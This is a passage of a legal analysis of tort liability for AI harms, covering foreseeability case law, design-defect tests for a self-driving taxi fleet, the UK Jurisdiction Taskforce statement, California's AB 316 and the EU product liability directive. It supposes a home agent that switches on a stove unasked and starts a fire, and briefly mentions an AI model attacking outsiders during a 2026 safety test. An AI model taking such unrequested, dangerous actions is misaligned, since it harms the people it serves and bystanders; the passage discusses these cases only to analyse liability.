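### How judges have described the danger

Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform in New York in 1924 when a man carrying a parcel jumped onto a moving train. Two guards helped him aboard and knocked the parcel onto the rails. It contained fireworks, though nothing on the outside showed this. The fireworks exploded, and some scales many feet away fell on Palsgraf. A jury awarded her damages, but in *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928) New York's highest court reversed the award by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo held that the guards might have been careless towards the man or his parcel, but owed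 no duty to a woman so far away, whom they had no reason to think they were endangering. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought everyone owes a duty to the world at large, and that the question was how far down the chain of consequences liability should extend.

The two *Wagon Mound* decisions arose from the same fire. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal probably set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the oil caught fire and burned the wharf. The wharf's owner sued, and the case reached the Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia. The trial judge had found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. But it was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf, and it did, so the owner would have won if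 "damage to the wharf" had been a precise enough description of the harm. In 1961 the Privy Council held that the defendant was liable only for the kind of damage it should have foreseen, and that damage by fire was a different kind from fouling.

The owners of two ships at the wharf sued separately over the same fire and presented different evidence. This time the trial judge found that the oil could catch fire on water, though it was very hard to ignite. In 1966 the Privy Council held that a competent ship's engineer would have known of this risk. The risk was tiny (Hand's P), but stopping the spill would have cost nothing (B), so there was no excuse for ignoring it, and the shipowners won. The evidence probably differed because the wharf owner's own men had been welding above the oil. In New South Wales at the time, a claimant's carelessness defeated the whole claim, so the wharf owner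 had good reason not to argue that anyone should have expected a fire.

Judges who agree that the injury must be of a foreseeable kind can also disagree about how broadly to define that kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, and went for tea. An eight-year-old boy took a lamp inside and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning him. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that it made no difference how they came about.

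A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a factory worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of molten chemicals at 800°C. After a minute or two, the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Later experiments showed that great heat made the cover give off water, which turned to steam. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but treated an eruption as a different danger and rejected the claim.

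These decisions are hard to reconcile. Both claimants should win if the danger is described as "burns from something hot", and both should lose if it is described as "an explosion of this sort". One possible distinction is that everyone knows paraffin burns, whereas nobody at the factory knew that the cover could react. But that distinction works only if the danger in *Hughes* is described as paraffin burning rather than paraffin vapour exploding.

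Courts have tended to use broader descriptions since then, particularly when someone has been physically injured. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them. The House of Lords held that the council should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt, even if not in this way. New York's highest court took a similar approach in *Derdiarian v Felix* (1980), where a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car hit a worker, who was burned by boiling liquid and caught fire. The court held that a jury could decide his claim against the contractor for failing to protect the site, because the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated".

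### One AI accident, described broadly and narrowly

Abungu imagines an AI agent that controls a home's thermostat and kitchen appliances. While the resident sleeps, it turns on the electric stove, something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose investigators find that the resident had asked for a warm kitchen by six, the heating had broken down, and the agent had used the only other source of heat it controlled. Nobody had programmed the agent to do this or tested it with the heating broken.

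| What the developer should have foreseen | Foreseeable? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may injure someone | Yes | Almost no injury by any agent is unforeseeable |
| An agent that controls a stove may start a fire | Yes | The developer must consider the dangers of the equipment |
| This agent would heat the kitchen with the stove when the heating failed | No | Almost any new failure is unforeseeable |

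The middle description fits the cases best. Under the first *Wagon Mound* decision, the developer is liable only if the kind of damage was foreseeable, and fire is an obvious danger of a stove. *Hughes* suggests that the agent's strange reason for using the stove makes no difference. The developer might rely on *Doughty* to argue that people know about forgetful cooks but not about agents that use stoves as heaters. That argument seems weak, because a hot stove caused the fire, and that is a familiar danger whatever the reason the stove was on.

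*Doughty* would be more useful to a developer whose system did harm through an ability that nobody knew it had. But this defence doesn't last long, because any factory that read about Doughty's accident could foresee the next eruption. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a safety test in July 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have imagined an agent doing that.

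Even when the harm is foreseeable, the resident has to prove a breach. Suppose that, for $2 per home, the developer could have required the resident's confirmation before the stove came on at night. If this would have removed a 1 in 200,000 chance of a fire causing $2 million of harm, the expected harm (P × L) is $10. That is more than the safeguard's cost, so leaving it out was careless. The developer could have added this safeguard without predicting that the heating would fail or what the agent would do about it.

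The taxi passenger's case is harder. A collision is the most foreseeable harm a car can cause, so foreseeability should not defeat her claim. But she must also identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, which is difficult when the failures follow no known pattern.

### Whether developers can plead that they could not predict the system

Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, accepts that a developer can't predict how a learning system will solve the problems it meets after release. Some writers have suggested that what the system learns after release could count as a superseding cause, an intervening event so unforeseeable that it frees the original wrongdoer from liability. Kowert thinks this defence will probably fail, and quotes Judge Posner's remark that a zoo that lets a tiger escape can't avoid liability by blaming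 the tiger. Most American courts now treat an intervening event as an ordinary question of foreseeability, and many ask only whether the injury was among the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless.

Abungu lists Kowert among the writers who see opaque AI as a problem for foreseeability, but Kowert's conclusion is closer to Abungu's. Kowert thinks developers will have to argue that further precautions would have cost too much, or that someone else deserves most of the blame. Most of Kowert's examples involve someone behaving badly towards the AI or with it, such as a driver who swerves at an autonomous car for fun. The argument that people foreseeably misuse things fits those cases, but not the stove fire, where the resident made an ordinary request.

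For accidents like that one, it is more useful to ask whether the category of harm was foreseeable. According to Abungu, Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen the category of harm, and that AI's unpredictability calls for adjusting tort law rather than replacing it. Gabriel Weil would similarly ask, at the proximate-cause stage, whether the general risk was foreseeable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, are less optimistic. They think some AI harms are not legally foreseeable, and that existing liability law is badly suited to assigning responsibility for them.

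These writers may disagree less than they seem to. A category of harm such as fire covers many failures even if nobody could predict how they would happen. It doesn't cover kinds of harm nobody had thought of, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi's argument is strongest for those. It's uncertain how many AI injuries will be of such kinds, but physical injuries mostly come from familiar things such as cars, drugs and fires.

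### Unpredictability as the developer's choice

Abungu goes further and argues that developers in particular should bear the consequences of unpredictability. Developers could build simpler systems, such as decision trees or sets of rules, that people can follow. They usually choose large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. They also choose to specify a reward and let the system find its own methods. Opacity and autonomy therefore result from design decisions, and Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers use them as an excuse.

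American courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about evidence. In *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Nobody saw them drown. Because a lifeguard would have been a witness, the California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths.

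Abungu's proposal concerns the duty stage. Courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. How much this would change depends on the state:

- Courts in Oregon already presume a duty in effect, so they would change nothing.
- Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for reasons of policy. Abungu would let them do so only in extraordinary cases, for example where national security is at stake.
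- Courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case, and they would have to adopt the broad category.

In the last group, the developer of the home agent might currently win before trial by showing that nobody could have expected the agent to use a stove as a heater. Under the proposal, the resident's claim would go to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether the fire was too remote.

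The argument is convincing when the developer had a real alternative. If a lender scores loans with an opaque network when a readable model would do as well, it is fair to make the lender pay for harm that results from the opacity. But a decision tree can't run a household on spoken requests, so the developer of a home agent mostly chooses between building a system that is hard to predict and not building one. Choosing to build it is like selling a new medicine before anyone knows all its side effects, and is a weaker reason to make the developer pay for unforeseen harm.

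Abungu also describes developers as putting accuracy and commercial success ahead of predictability. But accuracy may keep people safe. The taxi company's successor system is harder to predict but injures fewer people, so its developer gave up one safety advantage for a larger one. A jury could reasonably treat that choice differently from a decision to save money.

According to Abungu's article, a claim can also fail later, at proximate cause, because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer who loses the argument about the stove before the judge could therefore make it again to the jury. Abungu still thinks the later stages need no reform and writes that "the problem lies at the gate, not beyond it". The proposal gets the resident a trial, which matters because many claims settle once a trial is likely, but the parties could still argue over the level of description.

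The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that making people pay for unforeseeable harm won't make them more careful, since nobody can guard against what they can't foresee. Abungu replies that compensation matters too, and that liability may encourage general precautions such as more transparent models. The confirmation step for the stove supports this reply, because a developer can add the step without knowing what will go wrong.

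### What users can foresee and what makers could test

Developers often say that the user should have prevented the accident. Tesla argued this in a case over an Autopilot crash, and the jury was not persuaded. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* gives a general reason to doubt such arguments. People predict one another fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and habits. They apply the same instincts to AI systems, which sound human but fail in ways that people don't. Courts should therefore not expect ordinary users to foresee harmful AI behaviour.

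The makers can foresee more because they can run tests. But Rane thinks they currently have little incentive to look, because a company that tests thoroughly may find dangers it then can't deny knowing about. This is the paradox in the title. Rane would base responsibility on what each party knew or could have found out, and on what it did with that knowledge. Courts would start by presuming that AI behaves less predictably than people do. A maker could rebut the proposed presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its system's behaviour, or by having outsiders test the system on a representative sample of its real uses.

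A study by Schuff and colleagues supports the claim about users. People's confidence that they could predict a simple program had almost no raw correlation with how well they predicted it. However, players who worked with the AI adviser Marvin could learn a simple rule for its errors, so a court might expect more foresight from a nurse who has used a system every day for a year than from someone who bought it last week.

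How much makers could discover is less certain. The stove fire required a broken heating system, a request for warmth and control of the stove at the same time. A developer that tests every pair of faults and requests will still miss failures that need three things to coincide. Rane's argument therefore supports holding makers responsible for failures that reasonable testing would have revealed, but it doesn't show that testing would have revealed every failure.

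### Objections to a broad description

If it is enough to foresee that an agent may injure someone, foreseeability excludes almost nothing. Suppose a driver a mile away looks up at the smoke from the stove fire and hits a cyclist. The agent has, in a sense, injured the cyclist, so the injury would count as foreseeable. "An agent that controls a stove may start a fire" is a more useful description here, because the fire's foreseeable victims are the people near it, which excludes the cyclist.

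Abungu responds to the worry about nearly unlimited liability by arguing that a duty is only the first step in a claim. The proposal covers only personal injury, and the developer can still argue that it took care or that the injury was too remote. This is a good answer as long as juries describe the harm more narrowly at the later stages. If they don't, breach is the only real limit left. If a jury also decides that releasing an unpredictable agent was careless in itself, the developer would pay for nearly every injury, which is close to the strict liability that applies to dangerous activities such as blasting.

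A broad description of the harm also doesn't help divide the cost, because the developer of the home agent, the company that installed it and the landlord who ordered it could all foresee that an agent might hurt someone. Most American states let a jury assign each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the installer for ignoring a safety instruction, 25% on the landlord and 5% on the developer. If each pays only its own share, the developer owes $50,000. But some states keep joint and several liability, which lets the injured person collect the whole sum from any of them. In those states, if the installer and the landlord have no money, the developer pays $1 million. Kowert points out that AI companies will often be the defendants with the most money.

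To divide fault fairly, the jury needs to know more than that a risk existed. It needs to know who had seen the agent use appliances without being asked, who could have blocked it from the stove, and what that would have cost. A claimant shouldn't have to prove these details to get a trial, but they become important when several defendants dispute how much each should pay.

### The UK statement and the California statute

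The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but lawyers expect it to influence them. Its central conclusion, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI without a new liability regime.

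On autonomous behaviour, the statement says that a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that much will depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. This wording concerns whether the kind of act was foreseeable, while the *Wagon Mound* test concerns the kind of damage. If a home agent turned on an appliance without being asked and started a fire, the resident would probably succeed under both, because the act and the damage are both foreseeable. The results can differ when an agent causes an ordinary injury by doing something quite new, in which case the developer might do better under the UKJT's wording.

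The statement treats misuse differently. A knife maker knows that some buyers will stab people, but a criminal's decision usually breaks the causal link between the maker and the injury. An AI developer is likewise unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the system was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* argues that the comparison may be weaker than the UKJT suggests, because misusing an AI model could cause far more widespread damage than misusing a knife.

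Whether a developer owes a duty also depends on how general its product is. The maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to notice them and that they would cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, because people can use it in so many ways that any particular use may be hard to foresee. This is almost the reverse of Abungu's approach, under which a developer's duty would cover every personal injury its agent causes. It also leaves Rane's problem unsolved, since a developer that has not studied how people use its model can more easily say that it did not foresee a particular use.

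The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may show that other people were at fault.

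The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant succeeding with the autonomy argument, which the bill was meant to rule out in advance. Two industry groups worried that courts might read the earlier version as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the final text addresses their concern.

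The statute therefore stops the developer of the home agent from telling a Californian jury that the agent, and not the company, caused the fire. The developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent using the stove this way. Both arguments would use much the same evidence, that the agent worked out the method for itself. The statute leaves the jury to decide how precisely the company should have foreseen the harm.

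### Whether a record of unpredictability proves foreseeability

Suppose the home agent's developer compares two versions before release. It writes in an internal report that the new version completes more tasks, but that testers can't tell which ones it will get wrong. The developer releases the new version, and the stove fire follows. The resident's lawyer argues that the report proves the developer foresaw a failure.

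The report proves that the developer expected some failures, which would help to establish a duty in a court that asks only about a general class of risk. It proves less at the later stages. If the failures in testing were missed calendar entries and wrong shopping orders, the report doesn't show that anyone foresaw a fire. The resident would do better to point out that the developer gave an agent with unexplained failures control of a stove. The resident also has to show that the developer left out a reasonable precaution, since a developer can foresee a fire without being careless about it.

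A record can be even more damaging when the policy is predictable. If the developer had known from the report that the old version turns on the stove whenever the heating fails, and had sold it anyway, the resident would hardly need to argue about how precisely the harm had to be foreseen. The same applies to the taxi company that knows about its old system's accidents at night. Precise knowledge makes the harm foreseeable in detail and usually makes a precaution easy, so an overseer who has it and does nothing is in a very weak position. Acting on it, for example by arranging a handover, gives the overseer a good defence.

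An overseer gains little by keeping no record. Negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have known, so a developer can't escape liability by skipping tests that any careful competitor would run. A&O Shearman reports that, according to the UKJT, English courts can draw inferences in a claimant's favour when a defendant's failure to keep information has made the facts uncertain. A dated report of what the developer tested and found also gives it some protection against hindsight. Kowert warns that after an accident an expert can almost always describe a safer way to have written the software.

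When an overseer has recorded that nobody can predict where a policy will fail, the record matters most as a reason to choose safeguards that work wherever it fails. For the home agent, these include requiring confirmation before anything gets hot and limiting how long an appliance can run unattended. For the taxi company, they might include lower speeds, remote monitoring and a small fleet for the first few months. A developer who records the problem but takes none of these steps has given the claimant good evidence of carelessness.

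If the taxi company took every such precaution that was worth its cost, the passenger injured at noon should lose her negligence claim, even though everyone foresaw that the car would sometimes crash. She would instead have to argue that the car's driving system itself was faulty.

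## Design defect: comparing the new policy with the one it replaced

The passenger injured at noon has unusual evidence for a claim that the driving system is faulty. Until recently the same taxis ran on the old system, which rarely failed during the day and would probably have stopped before reaching the parked lorry.

In the United States, she first has to show that product liability law applies. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the law covers only products that someone sells or otherwise distributes. A company that trains its own driving system and sells only rides might fall outside it. Suppose the court lets her claim go ahead.

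### What users may expect, and whether risks outweigh benefits

American courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than its users may reasonably expect. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions, gives the example of a bicycle whose brakes don't hold. A jury can see that something is wrong with it without weighing costs and benefits. New Jersey judges seldom use this test, and the instructions reserve it for cases where such weighing is not appropriate.

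Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its usefulness. In the California version that Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant has to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had.

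The noon passenger would prefer the first test. People expect a car not to hit a parked lorry in daylight, even if the fleet as a whole now injures fewer people. But the test can favour a more dangerous system if its failures are predictable. If the company had told riders that the old system drove badly in the dark, a rider injured at night could hardly claim to have expected better. The company couldn't have told riders which trips to avoid with the new system.

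The test also works badly for pedestrians, who may have no expectations about a driving system. Ramakrishnan warns that a court may reject a bystander's claim because the product did what its users expected.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law that many courts follow. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, adopted in 1997, mainly uses a form of the risk-utility test. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant therefore usually has to show what design the manufacturer should have used instead.

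Henderson and Twerski, who drafted this rule, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They argue that most American courts already required an alternative design, and that consumer expectations can't work as a test on their own. Others objected strongly. The law firm Bradley (2014) quotes Frank Vandall's complaint that the requirement "contravenes the foundational policies of products liability law". In practice, an injured person may have to pay engineers to work out a design that nobody has built.

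### The old policy as a ready-made alternative

A replaced policy makes it much less expensive to show that an alternative design was practical. The company built the old policy, installed it in the same cars and ran it on the same streets, so it can't easily call the design impractical. The company also knows what the old policy cost and how often cars running it crashed. If the taxi stored its sensor data, engineers can run the old policy on the recording and see whether it would have braked, although they have to guess how other drivers would have responded.

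Suppose the taxis meet 10,000 dangerous situations a year, and the two systems have the same figures as the benefits office's. The old system injures someone in 360 of the 1,000 situations at night and in 40 of the 9,000 by day. The successor injures someone in 2% of situations at any hour, or 200 in all. The company has no human drivers to take over at night.

If the successor's failures are independent of the old system's, the successor fails in 2% of the 400 situations where the old system would have failed, or 8 of them. The old system would not have harmed the other 192 of the successor's 200 victims.

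| | Successor injures someone | Successor injures nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system would injure someone | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Old system would injure nobody | 192 | 9,408 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The new system also avoids injuring 392 people whom the old one would have injured, so total injuries fall by 200. Those 392 people will probably never know this, and they have no reason to sue. But the 192 people injured only under the new system can truthfully say that they would have been unhurt if the company had not changed its software.

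The figure of 192 assumes that the two systems fail independently. Two systems that the same engineers trained on similar data may well fail in some of the same situations. If the old system would also have failed in half of the situations where the successor fails, it would have spared only 100 people.

Each claimant has to prove that the old system would more likely than not have prevented her injury. If the two systems fail independently, the old one would have prevented a daytime injury with a probability of 99.6% and a night-time injury with a probability of 64%. Without recordings of the accidents, all 200 claimants could therefore meet this standard, although about 8 of them would have been injured under the old system too.

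### One accident or all of them

If courts compared designs accident by accident, the company would have to pay about 192 people for switching to a system that halved injuries. It might not do better by keeping the old system, because about 392 of that system's 400 victims could point to the new one as an alternative. Each design would therefore be defective compared with the other.

The old system's victims could do this only if the company had already developed a successor and they found out about it. If the company had never tried to improve its system, they would have to hire experts to design an alternative. Comparing the policies accident by accident would therefore make claims easiest against companies that improve their products.

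The *Restatement* avoids this result by requiring two comparisons. According to the draft comment that New Jersey Courts quote, the claimant must prove that a feasible and practical alternative would have reduced or prevented her own harm. Under the drafters' notes, the alternative must also make the product safer overall. If it doesn't, the fact that it would have avoided one injury "is of no moment". The noon passenger can use the old system to meet the first requirement but not the second, because it injures twice as many people.

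This seems the right way to decide whether the company should have kept the old system, because it also includes the people the new one spares from harm.

But the passenger doesn't have to propose the old system as a whole. New Jersey Courts also quote the legal scholar David Owen's "micro-balance" question, which is whether the manufacturer was right, on balance, to leave out a particular feature the claimant proposes. The passenger could propose that the taxis use the old system by day and the successor by night. As at the benefits office, this combination would cut the total from 200 to 60, and would almost certainly have spared her. The combination is possible only because the old system's failures are predictable.

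The company would reply that maintaining and testing two systems is expensive, and that switching between them creates new risks. Suppose the switching is safe and the arrangement costs $7 million a year. That is $50,000 for each of the 140 injuries it prevents, which is worth paying if the injuries are serious. Even then, showing that a better alternative existed wouldn't be enough for her to win. The jury would also have to find that the taxi was not reasonably safe without it.

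The result may also depend on which alternative the court considers. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road. The car may have done no worse than a human driver, who would probably not have seen her in time. But its laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, which was long enough to stop, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. The car would therefore face a much higher standard if the court compared it with the same car with automatic braking enabled.

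### Judging a fleet by its record

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed in 2017 that courts judge automated vehicles mainly by their overall record (surveyed in Pankey 2023, *Where Tech Meets Tort*). A single driving system controls every car in the fleet, so Geistfeld treats the fleet as having one driver. In his view, when a fully functioning system causes a crash, a court should look at how the whole fleet drives, whatever the circumstances of that crash.

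Geistfeld would treat the design as reasonably safe if tests before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the car's annual insurance premium. Two federal regulations, one on testing and one on disclosure, would make these rules uniform across the country. Pankey found that federal rules were still far from this.

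The manufacturer would remain strictly liable for faulty hardware and programming errors. It could also be liable in negligence if it designed the system to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Such a system could halve total injuries while increasing the danger to people outside the car.

Some fleets already seem to do much better than the threshold. Waymo reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which makes its cars about eleven times as safe by that measure (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, *Building Trust Through Transparency*, 2026). The noon passenger's design claim would fail if the successor taxi had a similar record and the company had given the required warning.

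Geistfeld's threshold gives developers a clear target and doesn't penalise them for replacing a good system with a better one. But because it compares the fleet with conventional vehicles, a company could make its system less safe and still meet it. If a company replaced a system eleven times as safe as human drivers with a cheaper one only three times as safe, injuries would nearly quadruple, yet the company would still clear the threshold. Under the *Restatement*, victims could point to the old system as an alternative that was safer overall, so the replaced policy is strong evidence against a company that has made its product more dangerous.

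Fleet averages can also hide where or when a system drives badly. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that net statistical safety is too abstract, and that developers need to address these "risk hot-spots". A court could look for them by asking for the fleet's record in conditions like those of the crash. For the noon passenger, the relevant figures are for daytime, when the successor causes 180 injuries and the old system would cause 40.

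Juries may also be difficult to persuade. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects people to judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. Jurors may therefore find it hard to accept that a car that hit a parked lorry was safe enough, though that wouldn't make them right to ignore the crash totals.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who compares automated cars to an experimental cancer drug. If the drug hurt someone, its maker couldn't escape the rules for drug trials by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. This is a good argument for careful testing before release, but a weaker one against comparing overall outcomes, because regulators approve drugs that harm some patients when the benefits to others are large enough.

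Geistfeld's approach distinguishes a malfunction from a crash by a fully functioning system, and this distinction is the hardest part of the approach to apply to a learned policy. When the successor hits the lorry, there may be no broken sensor or coding error, and the neural network has calculated what its training led it to calculate. The fleet's record protects the company if that counts as full functioning, but the record may not help, however good it is, if hitting a parked lorry is itself a malfunction.

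### Proof when nobody can find the flaw

When a product plainly goes wrong for unknown reasons, the malfunction doctrine already lets a claimant use the failure itself as evidence of a defect. She has to show that such accidents usually result from a defect and that other causes don't fully explain this one. New Jersey's highest court adopted this rule from section 3 of the *Restatement* in *Myrlak v Port Authority* (1999), after a man's chair collapsed at work. Drivers have made similar arguments about Toyotas that accelerated unexpectedly.

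The doctrine helps the noon passenger because she doesn't need to find the part of the network that failed or propose a better one. But the company can argue that cars from careful developers also crash occasionally, so a crash alone doesn't prove a defect. This argument is stronger for a collision in heavy traffic than for one with a stationary lorry in good light.

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar doctrine in negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many AI agents. If a model clearly malfunctions, a jury could find for the claimant without further evidence that the developer was careless, although the developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could go further and make the developer prove this.

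Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The other covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

The proposal uses negligence partly because design is often the wrong thing to examine. Developers write some instructions for a foundation model, but training finds its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ramakrishnan calls the weights "discovered rather than designed". If a developer missed a dangerous tendency because it tested too little, asking jurors whether it tested enough is simpler than asking them to imagine an alternative design, which may confuse them.

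Negligence also covers harm from models that nobody has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on online message boards. The agent encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother probably has no product liability claim, but he can sue the developer for negligence.

Strict liability would help such claimants even more, but Ramakrishnan thinks it could weaken a developer's incentive to prevent disasters it can't pay for. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release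 could help it avoid liability.

One objection is that claimants who can rely on a malfunction have less reason to investigate what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan replies that it may be unfair to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Claimants would still look for evidence of serious carelessness, because it can increase their damages.

The doctrine also works only if careless developers' models malfunction much more often than those of careful developers. If half of all developers are careless and their models malfunction four times as often, they account for 80% of malfunctions, and a jury can reasonably infer carelessness from a malfunction. If their models malfunction only 1.2 times as often, the share is about 55%, barely above the 50% a jury would have assumed before hearing of the malfunction.

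For an emergent failure that no reasonable testing would reveal, the two rates may be almost equal. The doctrine is therefore more convincing for familiar failures, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, than for new ones. With a new kind of failure, requiring the developer to prove it took care would be closer to strict liability than to an inference from the evidence.

### European rules from 9 December 2026

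The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its developers supply it commercially. The Directive also covers manufacturers that develop products for their own use and put them into service commercially, so the noon passenger wouldn't have to show that the taxi company sold or distributed its driving system.

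People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data they don't use professionally at all. They can't claim for financial loss alone, so someone who lost money because the benefits office's policy rejected a valid claim would need a different legal route.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. A substantially modified product counts as a new product, even if the modification comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. Replacing a taxi's driving system could be a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard, such as scattered failures by day, and the manufacturer did not foresee the change in performance in its original risk assessment.

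Member states have to write the Directive into national law by the same date. A directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until the state has done so. If a country is late, an injured person has to rely on that country's existing law, which the courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but courts consider what the public at large may expect, so pedestrians' expectations count too. The company can't make a defective taxi acceptable just by warning riders that it drives badly at night. Claimants don't have to propose an alternative design.

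Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The Directive goes further in one of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose), which states that a company that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should be liable for the resulting harm.

That wording doesn't settle the matter against developers of unpredictable policies, although it seems to. Recitals help courts interpret the rules but can't override them, and the rules still require a defect. The passage also follows a sentence about products that learn after release, whereas the successor taxi's policy may stay fixed once training ends. A court might still apply the passage to a fixed policy that behaves unexpectedly in new conditions, because the same recital mentions a general expectation that manufacturers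 design software to prevent hazardous behaviour.

Article 7 also provides that a product isn't defective solely because a better one, including an update, is already on the market or arrives later. People injured by the old taxi system therefore can't win merely by showing that its successor is better. The noon passenger can't rely on a comparison with the old system alone either, though it could still support her other evidence.

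Article 10 makes the defect easier to prove. A court must presume one if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A taxi that drives into a parked lorry in daylight looks similar, though the company will probably argue that even a well-designed car sometimes crashes. The presumption of a defect would be stronger than the American malfunction doctrine, which usually only lets a jury infer one.

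If the court doesn't accept that the malfunction was obvious, the passenger can still establish a defect by showing that one is likely, provided technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can also ask for the company's internal comparison of the two driving systems.

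The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It would probably present the fleet's overall record, but the Directive doesn't specify how much weight a court should give to a fall in total injuries when the product has failed one person in an obvious way. Even if the court finds a defect, the company may avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered it. Article 11 provides this defence, though Article 18 allows member states to restrict it.

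## The development-risk defence: harms that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence is a producer's plea that nobody could have discovered the defect. If the taxi company succeeds with it, the passenger injured at noon bears the cost of her injury, even though she knew less about the danger than the company did.

### A compromise after thalidomide

The defence came out of arguments about medicines. In 1957 a German company began selling thalidomide without prescription as a sedative, and doctors recommended it to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a letter from an Australian doctor, William McBride, reporting malformations in about 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug.

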